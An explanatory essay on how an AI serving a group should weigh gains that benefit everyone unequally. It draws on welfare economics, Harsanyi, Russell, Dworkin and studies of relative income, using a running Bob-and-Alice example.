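# How AI serving many people should weigh gains that benefit everyone unequally

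## What counts as a gain for everyone

An AI system that acts for a group will sometimes have an option that makes every member better off but puts some far ahead of the rest. Whether it should take such options is a question for ethics, welfare economics (the branch of economics that judges how good outcomes are for the people in them) and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people want). The question is difficult because many people dislike falling behind others even when they gain too. An AI that serves them has to decide how much weight, if any, to give that dislike.

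Suppose an AI manages a cooperative with two members, Bob and Alice. It can leave things as they are, with each member at 5 units of own well-being, or adopt a plan that gives Bob 6 units and Alice 10. Own well-being is how well a person's life goes apart from any comparison with others or concern for them. Nobody can measure it in units like these, and comparing Bob's units with Alice's requires a further assumption, but the numbers make it possible to state exactly where people disagree about the plan.

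Economists call this kind of change a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto principle is the further judgement that one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. The usual social welfare functions, which are formulas that rank outcomes by everyone's well-being, give the same result. Two of them appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Sum-utilitarianism ranks the plan higher because the total is 16 units with it and 10 without it. Maximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, also ranks the plan higher because that person has 6 units with it and 5 without it. The plan therefore creates no conflict between raising the total and protecting the worst-off. People who disagree about the plan often disagree about what "better off" means.

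### Three measures

The simplest measure is goods, such as money or free time. Suppose the plan raises weekly pay from $500 each to $600 for Bob and $1,000 for Alice. Both gain by this measure, and anyone can check that from the payroll. But if Bob's extra $100 came with night shifts that wrecked his sleep, the plan could be a Pareto improvement in goods and still lower his well-being.

In this case, Bob's own well-being rises from 5 to 6, after accounting for any night shifts. That number excludes how he compares with Alice, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Envy*, some subjectivist theories of well-being would count a person's concern with what others have as part of their well-being, while most objective theories would not. Leaving the comparison out of the definition lets us ask separately what weight it deserves,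 but does not settle that dispute.

A third measure is overall preference, a person's ranking of outcomes with everything counted, including feelings about what others have. Bob may agree that his life would go better under the plan and still rank the equal outcome higher because he cannot stand to see Alice so far ahead. The plan is then not a Pareto improvement by this measure, but neither is moving from the plan back to equality, since Alice would object. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two outcomes, so the AI needs another rule for weighing Bob's objection against Alice's gain.

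It is easy to choose a measure without noticing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and returns one outcome. It then applies standard tests from voting theory. One is Pareto efficiency, which requires that the system never pick an outcome if everyone considers another possible outcome at least as good and someone considers it strictly better. Because the test uses stated preferences, Bob's wish not to be outdone counts just as his wish for more pay does. Both the plan and the equal outcome pass if he states that wish, but only the plan passes if he is ashamed of it and keeps quiet. The paper adds that the test does not measure fairness, since an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else can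 also pass.

### When Bob would rather have less

How strong must Bob's dislike of being behind be before he turns down a gain? The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a simple function that gives an answer. They wanted to explain why people in bargaining experiments give up money rather than accept a small share, while people in competitive markets put up with very uneven results. For two people, i and j, the function is:

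U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is what person i gets and x_j is what the other person gets. The α term subtracts α units of satisfaction for each unit by which i is behind, and the β term subtracts β units for each unit by which i is ahead. U_i ranks outcomes for person i with this comparison to the other person included, so it is a simple model of overall preference.

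Under the plan, Bob has 6 units and trails Alice by 4, so his score is 6 − 4α. In the equal outcome there is no gap, and his score is 5. He prefers the equal outcome when 6 − 4α is less than 5, which happens when α exceeds 0.25. In this model, the threshold is Bob's gain divided by the gap that comes with it, so even a mild dislike of being behind can lead him to reject a plan if its gains are unequal enough. If the plan gave Alice 7 units, Bob would refuse only if α were above 1, but if it gave her 26, he would refuse if α were just over 0.05.

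Alice's score under the plan is 10 − 4β, so she would prefer equality only if β exceeded 1.25, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. They keep β below 1 because at β = 1 a person who is ahead would throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead, which they find very implausible. They also assume that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from a person who is ahead, and behaviour in bargaining experiments suggests to them that a few such people exist.

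In the experiments, x is money. The players are strangers who enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random, so an even split is the natural point of comparison. Bob and Alice have a history, and for them x is each person's own well-being. An α that fits choices over dollars may not fit choices over units of well-being, and published estimates of α differ a good deal even for dollars. The function is also linear, so the tenth unit of a gap hurts as much as the first. Fehr and Schmidt chose a linear function for simplicity and concede that it may not be fully realistic.

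A low U_i means that Bob would turn the plan down, but that doesn't establish that the plan would harm him. Still, some evidence suggests that comparisons affect how people feel as well as what they choose. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Clark and Oswald of roughly 10,000 people in Britain, which estimated what each person could expect to earn given their characteristics. Other things equal, the higher this estimate, the less satisfied people were with their jobs. Job satisfaction is only part of how well a life goes, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss α as a quirk of laboratory games.

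### Envy and its neighbours

Bob's refusal could come from several motives, and they do not all have the same claim on the AI's attention.

Envy is a loss of satisfaction because someone else has more. Bob is pleased with his 6 units until he hears about Alice's 10, and if she dropped to 6 his distress would go away. Psychologists distinguish malicious envy, which moves people to pull the other person down, from benign envy, which moves them to improve their own position (Van de Ven, 2016, in *Envy and Its Consequences*). A benignly envious Bob would accept the plan and try to reach 10 himself, so only malicious envy gives him a motive to block it. Even then, blocking the plan is a strong step, because Bob would lose a unit of his own well-being. Philosophers often describe the envious person as preferring that neither party have some good to the rival's having it alone, and that preference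 doesn't require the envious person to give anything up.

Pride here means satisfaction from having more than someone else. If Alice is proud, she enjoys her 10 units more when Bob has 6 than when he has 10, so her β in the function is negative. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the results of the experiments under study. They could affect the decisions of an AI that adds up everyone's satisfaction, because Alice's pleasure in the gap would count in favour of widening it.

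Spite does not depend on how much one person has compared with another. Suppose Alice has 3 units and Bob has 6, and he would be glad to hear that a pipe had burst in her kitchen. He wants her to do badly, and envy cannot be the reason, because she already has less than he does. Envy, pride and spite all produce what economists and philosophers call negative altruism, a preference that others be worse off for its own sake.

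Inequality aversion is a willingness to give something up to reduce a gap, whether one is behind or ahead. It is clearest in someone who is ahead. If Alice offers to take 9 units so that Bob can have 7, envy cannot be her reason; in the function, she makes the offer once β exceeds 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the old charge that egalitarians are merely envious in a similar way, arguing that sincere egalitarians also object to inequalities that favour them, which envy cannot explain. The inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt model is narrower than egalitarianism, because in their model Bob minds gaps between himself and others but is indifferent to a gap between two strangers.

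A complaint of unfairness is different again, because it makes a moral claim. Bob may say that he and Alice worked the same hours, or that Alice drafted the plan and gave herself the larger share. Philosophers call the matching emotion resentment. Unlike envy, it requires a moral complaint, justified or not. If Bob and Alice had agreed to toss a coin for the larger share and Alice had won, Bob would no longer have a complaint about her drafting, but he might well still envy her. In practice, it is hard to tell the two apart by asking people, since envious people tend to find a moral complaint to justify their envy.

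The function cannot separate these motives either. Envy, aversion to being behind and a sense of unfair treatment can each lead Bob to reject 6 units, and an economist who fits the function to his choice will record a positive α in every case. Fehr and Schmidt knew this and left intentions out of the formula to keep it tractable. An AI that knows only that Bob refused also cannot tell which motive he had.

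### Where AI systems meet the problem

Until recently, most AI assistants served one person at a time, but some now serve groups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant for the workplace chat service Slack in which a single Claude serves everyone in a channel, and administrators can cap what each channel spends. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a whole team shares. When several colleagues share one assistant and one spending cap, choosing whose work it does first is already a small decision about how to distribute its benefits.

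In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) formally define a shared assistant's goal as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 models, but only on tasks with the weights and utilities fixed in advance, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In Bob and Alice's case, the choice of utility can change the result. With equal weights and own well-being as the utility, the plan scores 16 and equality scores 10. With the Fehr-Schmidt score as the utility, the plan's total falls to 16 − 4(α + β), and equality wins only if α and β together exceed 1.5. Below that threshold, there is a wide range in which Bob prefers equality but the sum still favours the plan, so counting his dislike of the inequality does not give him a veto.

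Other systems divide a scarce resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had AI agents run jobs for 4 to 16 researchers on an overnight computing budget too small for all of them. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents that each served one researcher and could message one another achieved 30%. This gives groups a practical reason to let one AI handle the whole division. However, the score counted only the total value of finished work. Paliskara and colleagues separately measured how evenly the results were spread across four users, and found that Opus 5 spread them more evenly than Claude Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. A user who looked only at the total would not see this difference between models. The literature covered by the scoping review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve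 Others* (2026) contains no mechanism shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a plan that is both feasible and equitable.

The problem also arises during training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers that rate well. Yang and colleagues point out that this method typically reduces everyone's preferences to one number, the reward. Once the ratings are combined, that number doesn't show whether a rater liked an answer for what it gave them or for what it denied somebody else.

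The stakes would be far higher for the systems that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers in *If We Succeed* (2022). He estimates that AI able to do most of what people can do might raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that only the top eighth or so of Americans now exceed, which would lift world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He also warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the benefits, and expects finite things such as land and human attention to become relatively more expensive. These relative prices matter when measuring a gain, because a person whose income doubles while other people's rises tenfold may be able to afford less land than before, and so has a reason other than envy to mind being behind. Russell lists "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open problems for a machine whose actions affect more than one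 person. Positional goods are those that people value partly because others have less of them.

### Four positions on the plan

One view, close to Russell's own proposal, is that an AI should ignore envy and pride, so Bob's distress at Alice's 10 units gives it no reason to refuse the plan. A second view is that relative standing is part of how well people's lives go, so an AI that ignores it overstates how much the plan benefits Bob. A third is that the gap between 6 and 10 is bad in itself, whatever Bob and Alice feel about it, and that an AI should weigh this against the gains. A fourth is that the AI should accept gains of this size but divide them by a fair rule, such as one that aims for an "envy-free" division, in which nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

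## The case for leaving envy and pride out

Anyone who wants an AI to ignore Bob's envy must also say how it should treat his other preferences. Russell's account, like much work in AI alignment, is broadly utilitarian. The AI adds up everyone's utilities and picks the option with the highest total. The usual justification for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem doesn't settle whether envy belongs in the sum, so Harsanyi needed a separate moral argument to exclude it.

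### Why add utilities at all

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a planner who chooses for a group when results are uncertain. He assumed that each member ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The planner also ranks prospects by expected utility, but on a separate scale. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle, under which the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, which Mongin (1994) writes as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b. Some of the weights aᵢ can be negative under these assumptions, but they are all positive if the planner also prefers any prospect that is better for someone and worse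 for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the two-person case with little more than coin tosses. Put each member on a scale from 0, for their worst possible result, to 1, for their best. Suppose a plan gives Alice a result with utility a and Bob a result with utility b. In a joint toss, heads gives both of them their results under the plan and tails gives both their worst. In a split toss, heads gives Alice her result and Bob his worst, and tails gives Bob his result and Alice her worst. Either way, Alice has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the planner must be too. If V is the planner's utility and V(0, 0) = 0, then:

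½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

The value of the plan is therefore a part for Alice plus a part for Bob. Alice's part is a fixed weight times *a*, because she is indifferent between her result and a gamble that gives her best result with probability *a* and her worst otherwise, and Bob gets the same thing in both cases. The same reasoning applies to Bob's part.

The joint toss leaves Bob and Alice lucky or unlucky together, while the split toss always leaves exactly one of them with the worst result. Someone who cares about equality might object that, under Harsanyi's premises, the planner can't prefer the joint toss for that reason. Critics can reject the Pareto principle for risky prospects while keeping it for outcomes that are certain, or follow the economist Peter Diamond in denying that the planner should maximise expected utility. Neither reply counts against Bob and Alice's plan,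 because it involves no risk.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, but later authors supplied sound proofs. A more serious limit is that the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, a condition that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) calls implicit. Russell gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. A robot can please both by promising the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. When beliefs differ like this, the weight on each person's utility has to change over time according to how well their beliefs match events.

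The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with utility equal to the square root of well-being. The sum of utilities is then higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other has 0, although both total 10. So the theorem is compatible with giving priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options. If that ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the result is a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum.

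This dispute doesn't affect the case for the plan. The square roots of 6 and 10 add up to about 5.6, against 4.5 for two fives, and any other function that rises with a person's own well-being would also favour the plan. It matters more whether each person's utility measures their own well-being or their overall preference. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that would act on what humanity would want after reflection. It advises designers to give up a separate term for equality if the term conflicts with the axioms. But if Bob's utility measures his overall preference, the sum already includes his dislike of the gap without a separate term.

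### Goodwill towards Bob and harm to Alice

Harsanyi took up this problem in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). He held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, but he excluded wants that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". A utilitarian takes other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them. Harsanyi's reason for the exclusion, which Russell quotes, is that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. Goodwill towards a sadist is a reason to make the sadist's life better, but the victim has an equal claim to that goodwill.

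The argument fits sadism better than envy. A sadist wants help in hurting someone, whereas Bob asks the AI to turn down a plan. Turning it down would leave Alice at her current 5 units, and whether that hurts her depends on the baseline, the situation from which we measure gains and losses. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that it would deprive Alice of 5 more units and Bob of 1, so anyone with goodwill towards either of them would favour the plan.

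Bob's distress is harder to dismiss, because it is part of his own life. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), distinguishes caring how others fare from the effect their fortunes have on one's own happiness. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore the concern itself, whether kind or malicious, and count happiness. On this view, the AI should disregard Bob's wish that Alice not have 10 units but count any misery her 10 units cause him. Before counting that misery, the plan adds 6 units of well-being in total, so it would still be a net gain if his misery subtracted less than that.

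Harsanyi also excluded choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this exclusion makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The objection has less force against excluding envy, because ignoring Bob's envy mainly limits his say over Alice's life, whereas overruling his rash choices takes away some of his control over his own.

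### Envy and pride in Russell's model

Russell turns Harsanyi's proposal into a small model, also with two people called Alice and Bob. Each person's utility is their own well-being plus a caring factor times the other person's well-being. For Bob:

U_Bob = w_Bob + C·w_Alice

If C is positive, Bob is kind and will give up some of his own well-being to help Alice. If C is zero, he is selfish. If C is negative, he shows negative altruism: he is happier when she does badly, even if nothing else changes for him. Russell acknowledges considerable dispute about whether preferences divide neatly into these two parts, and sets it aside.

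An endnote adds envy and pride. Let E be what Bob loses for each unit by which Alice is ahead, and P what he gains for each unit by which he is ahead:

U_Bob = w_Bob + C·w_Alice − E·(w_Alice − w_Bob) + P·(w_Bob − w_Alice)

Collecting the terms for each person gives:

U_Bob = (1 + E + P)·w_Bob + (C − E − P)·w_Alice

Envy (E) and pride (P) both reduce the weight on Alice's well-being in Bob's utility, just as sadism does by lowering C. Once E + P exceeds C, that weight is negative, and Bob's utility rises when Alice's life gets worse. He may not wish her harm for its own sake, but an AI that maximises his utility would treat harm to her as a benefit to him.

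Suppose Bob has E = 0.5 and C = P = 0. His utility is 1.5 times his own well-being minus half of Alice's. He scores the equal outcome 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 and the plan 9 − 5 = 4, so he opposes the plan. Without envy, he scores the two outcomes 5 and 6, so he supports the plan.

Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. Because it is linear, the formula's envy term becomes a bonus when Bob is ahead, so envy and pride are interchangeable. Fehr and Schmidt's function instead has separate terms for being behind and being ahead. Russell also notes that people typically compare visible things such as possessions and status, so Bob may envy Alice's new car without seeing how hard she worked for it.

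Counting Bob's envy would change the weight given to each person's well-being, though, as with the Fehr-Schmidt scores, it would not give him a veto over the plan. If Alice is selfish and free of envy, the sum of their utilities is 1.5·w_Bob + 0.5·w_Alice, so a unit of well-being for Bob counts three times as much as a unit for her. Given a choice between 1 extra unit for Bob and 2 for Alice, the AI would help Bob. If E were above 1, Alice's weight would be negative, and the AI could raise the total by harming her without improving Bob's well-being. If both were equally envious, the extra terms would cancel and the sum would be w_Bob + w_Alice. In this model, counting envy favours whoever is more envious, rather than equality as such, and gives people a reason to exaggerate their envy. This is a stronger argument for the filter than the plan is.

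### Russell's hesitation

Russell's January 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give a blunt instruction: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". *Human Compatible*, published later that year, is more cautious. Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to discount sadism and malice, and suggests that a robot might give "little or no weight" to pride and envy as well, but he sees difficulties. Caring and envy pull in opposite directions, so an AI may struggle to tell a person who cares a lot but is envious from one who cares only a little. He also worries that pride and envy are so common that ignoring them could have large effects, and that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in the positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others.

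Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child, yet said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. The story shows that such feelings can outlast severe losses of one's own, though one story can't show how common they are. Russell also cites social identity theory, which holds that people's self-esteem depends on their standing within a group and on the group's standing relative to others. In 2022, Russell still listed the preferences of "evil individuals" as an open problem.

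The worry about self-respect, which the philosopher John Rawls developed at length, doesn't necessarily defeat the filter. If falling behind Alice damages Bob's self-respect, his own well-being may suffer, and the figure of 6 units should already include that loss. The AI can count the loss and still ignore any further wish he has that Alice not be ahead. This reply requires separating the damage from the wish. If nobody can do that, giving envy no weight may also leave out a real loss to Bob.

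### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for a similar exclusion from a different starting point. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished a personal preference, about what one gets oneself, from an external preference, about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from their admirers' preferences. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. Utilitarianism is attractive partly because everyone counts equally, but counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much other people like them. Contempt can likewise reduce a person's share, and racial prejudice was one of Dworkin's main examples.

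The effect can be large in a group. Suppose Alice belongs to a cooperative with 19 other members, each of whom cares about her slightly, with C = 0.1. Each unit of her well-being adds 1 to her own utility and 0.1 to everyone else's, so it raises total utility by 2.9. If they all dislike her slightly, with C = −0.1, it lowers the total by 0.9. An AI that maximised the total would then raise it by making her life worse, even though no member feels strongly about her.

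The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this is not double counting. The swimmer and the admirer each have one preference, and ignoring the admirer's would leave it uncounted. Hart has a point about the arithmetic, but Alice's well-being still counts for 2.9 or −0.9 depending on her popularity, which is hard to reconcile with treating her as an equal. Dworkin doubted that a democratic vote could separate the two kinds of preference, so he wanted individual rights to protect people from the result. An AI that could ask people about their reasons might separate the two kinds better than a ballot does.

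The political theorist Robert Goodin defended this kind of filtering in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). Laundering removes some preferences before anyone adds them up, whereas a right rules out certain results afterwards, whatever people want. Goodin argued that laundering need not conflict with respect for people's preferences. We respect preferences because we respect the people who have them, and that gives us no reason to honour a preference that degrades somebody else. People also launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. If Bob is ashamed of his envy and keeps it to himself, he has filtered it out himself. Self-censorship avoids some of the paternalism of having a designer filter preferences, though it would give shameless people an advantage over modest ones.

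Filtering can also take place during training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes removing human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting AI agents for how well they do relative to others. Unlike Goodin, the Center aims to keep the AI itself from becoming spiteful. An AI without spite could be easier for others to exploit, but the Center does not think this makes reducing spite harmful on balance. Russell's design is supposed to keep the AI from becoming spiteful in another way, because a machine that learns what people want does not have to adopt their wants as its own.

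### Why keep kindness?

If Bob's hostility towards Alice doesn't count, it may seem arbitrary to count his affection for her. Harsanyi answers that helping Bob act on his affection is compatible with goodwill towards everyone, while helping him act on malice is not. But this does not answer Dworkin, because counting the affection still gives Alice more weight than other people. Ng also treats kindness and malice alike, and calls it "multiple counting" to count a pure concern for others. The table shows how much a unit of each person's own well-being adds to the sum under each approach when Alice is selfish and free of envy.

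| Bob's attitude to Alice | Count everything | Drop hostile preferences (Harsanyi) | Drop all external preferences (Dworkin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (C = 0.5) | Bob 1, Alice 1.5 | Bob 1, Alice 1.5 | Bob 1, Alice 1 |
| Envious (E = 0.5) | Bob 1.5, Alice 0.5 | Bob 1, Alice 1 | Bob 1, Alice 1 |

All of these weights favour the plan, which raises both people's own well-being. They can lead to different decisions when one person's gain is another's loss, and keeping kindness can then have the odd result of giving someone less because they are kind. Suppose Bob and Alice share 100 hours of the AI's time, and each person's own well-being rises with the logarithm of their hours, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. If Alice is selfish and Bob is kind, with C = 0.5, the AI maximises the sum of their utilities by giving Alice 60 hours and Bob 40.

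Russell anticipates this objection and replies that Bob would be at peace with the result, and would even resist a transfer from Alice because it would lower his overall happiness. But in this example, Bob would take about 67 hours if he could choose the split himself, so he would welcome a transfer. The problem is general, because at the split that maximises the sum, moving a little time from Alice to Bob lowers her utility and must raise his by about the same amount. Russell adds that Bob would need a different model if he resented the inequality, but Bob has a reason to object here even without resentment.

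Dropping all external preferences solves the problem. The AI then counts only each person's own well-being and gives Alice and Bob 50 hours each, and Bob can still give some of his to Alice. The drawback is that the AI ignores something Bob may care about deeply. A father may want the AI to put his daughter first, and it seems wrong to treat that as a mistake in the data. A reasonable compromise is to let people give their own share to those they love, without letting their affection increase the combined share the AI sets aside for giver and recipient.

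### What happens to a fair complaint?

Harsanyi's list of excluded motives includes resentment, but Bob's resentment may be justified if Alice cheated when she drafted the plan. Russell's formula, like Fehr and Schmidt's, cannot distinguish justified resentment from envy, because it includes people's levels of well-being but not how they reached them.

One reply is that the AI can drop Bob's anger from the sum and still investigate his complaint. Whether Alice cheated doesn't depend on how angry he is, and a patient victim deserves the same remedy as a furious one. Russell treats revenge similarly. He accepts that punishment helps keep members of a community in line, but thinks a policy based on deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. That policy could be justified by weighing the harm to the wrongdoer against the benefit to everyone else, without counting the victim's pleasure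 in the punishment. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* also separates spite, envy and malice from a willingness to punish people who violate social norms.

This reply works only if the AI has some standard of fairness besides the sum of utilities. Without one, ignoring resentment would let Alice keep whatever she gained by cheating. Russell leaves some room for such a standard. He allows that some people want to avoid severe inequality even when that lowers the total, and he does not class their preference as negative altruism. But this gives Bob a reason to present his envy as a principle, and the AI has to decide whether to believe him.

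### Are preferences the right thing to add?

A deeper objection is that designers should not start from preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the idea that an AI serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, which would undermine a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are morally acceptable. To exclude envy, for example, Harsanyi had to bring in a moral principle from outside his theorem. They also warn that a sum of stated preferences may not reflect people's welfare.

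Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. The cooperative's members could decide in advance whether their assistant should consider complaints about relative standing. Bob would then have had a say in any rule that excludes his envy, instead of having a designer impose it. Envy could still influence the negotiation, though perhaps less if nobody knew yet who would come out ahead. The members would also have to interpret their agreement when a new kind of plan came up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the paper as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

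*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, using quicker rules of thumb where working out a full agreement would take too much effort. Yang and colleagues, however, still proposed adding up preferences in 2026, using a weighted sum. Agreed norms could limit what an AI may do to maximise such a sum, but someone would still have to decide whether Bob's utility includes his envy.

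## The case for counting relative standing

Relative standing, meaning how a person's position compares with others', can affect which home they can afford, how other people treat them and whether they think they are good at their work. Ignoring Bob's envy of Alice could therefore overlook more than his feelings about her. If standing is part of how well a life goes, a plan that raises everyone's income can still harm someone whose standing falls.

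### Goods that not everyone can have

The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people who have enough to live on want more wealth mainly for the esteem it brings. Esteem depends on having more than others and letting them see it, so people buy expensive things for show, which Veblen called conspicuous consumption. He thought economic growth could never satisfy this desire, because not everyone can move up the ranking at once.

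In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch applied a similar idea to positional goods, such as a house in quiet countryside, a senior job or a degree that sets its holder apart. Standing on tiptoe helps one person in a crowd see better, but not if everyone does it. Likewise, extra degrees do little for graduates who all want the same few jobs.

Suppose Bob and Alice both want the only flat near the cooperative, and the landlord will let it to the higher bidder. When each earns $500 a week, Bob has an even chance of getting it. If his pay rises to $600 and hers to $1,000, she can outbid him, so he ends up with more money but a longer walk to work. He would suffer this loss even if he wished Alice well, so an AI that ignores envy should still count the loss as part of his own well-being. Russell cites Veblen and Hirsch on positional goods.

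### Frank's comparison with pollution

A factory that dirties a river harms people downstream who had no say in it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The economist Robert Frank applies the idea to rank, reasoning that when one person moves ahead, this harms those who fall behind. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that many of these harms are large and tangible, and that the people who suffer them are poorly equipped to avoid them. He therefore thinks they pass a test he takes from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others.

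Schools are one of Frank's usual examples. Where the better schools are in expensive areas, parents who want a school of average quality have to spend about as much on housing as the average family. If other families start spending more, these parents must also spend more or accept a worse school. Once everyone has spent more, half the children are still in the bottom half of schools.

Frank proposes a tax similar to those on factory pollution. People could still compete, but competing would cost more. If Bob and Alice both work weekends to outbid each other for the flat, one of them still gets it, but both lose their weekends. If a tax led both to take weekends off, they could be better off without any change in who gets the flat.

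The policy would have to target goods for which people care about their relative position. A Swedish survey described in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* found that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety compared. If the cooperative's members have similar preferences, giving Alice more free time would harm Bob less than giving her more money.

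### More money or a higher rank?

In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, they asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others.

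People seem more willing to give up income for rank when the amounts are larger. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes results for two versions of this question, in which a third of respondents chose rank when it meant earning $50,000 instead of $100,000, and 48% did when it meant earning $200,000 instead of $400,000. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such answers also depend on how the survey is structured, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income.

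People's actual choices don't easily show whether they care about relative standing. Luttmer (2004) points out in *Neighbors as Negatives* that people usually have to take other people's incomes as given. Someone who cares about rank will then try to earn more, just as someone who cares only about money would.

*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) asked 4,934 Americans to choose between imaginary situations that varied their own income, the average income and what others believed they earned. To discourage people from posing as modest, the preferred version paid them for predicting the most popular answer. On average, the choices implied that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income by 1%. If that rate held for much larger changes, a typical participant in Bob's place would accept the plan, because a 20% raise would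 outweigh the doubling of Alice's pay. Some participants would have paid to raise other people's incomes.

Bottan and colleagues estimate that people's actual relative income matters to them at most 19.3% as much as what others believe it to be. People would give up 0.259% of their income to make others think they earned 1% more. If so, an AI could easily protect Bob by keeping each member's share private, though secrecy would also make an unfair division harder to spot.

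### Neighbours' earnings and happiness

Luttmer used a US survey in which people rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. The main analysis matched 8,944 observations of people who were married or living with a partner to average earnings in areas of about 150,000 inhabitants. In the simplest comparison, people with 10% higher household income reported happiness about 0.02 points higher, while people in areas with 10% higher average earnings reported happiness about 0.02 points lower.

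If the same figures applied to two colleagues, the plan would harm Bob. His pay would rise by 20% but Alice's would double, so his happiness would fall by about 0.1 points and hers would rise by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Bob would gain only if his own income mattered to him more than about 3.8 times as much as Alice's. Using a better measure of people's own income, Luttmer estimated that it mattered more than neighbours' earnings, though the difference was not statistically significant. On that estimate, everyone would be happier if all incomes rose by the same percentage.

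Luttmer tested several other explanations. Renters didn't suffer more than owners, as they should have if expensive housing were to blame. The effect was stronger for people who often socialised with their neighbours, but not for those who often saw friends from elsewhere. People with richer neighbours also reported more financial worries and more arguments about money, so they probably weren't just using a stricter definition of happiness. When Luttmer compared people with their own earlier answers, the effect was similar in size but less certain. There was no significant effect on self-rated health or the overall depression score.

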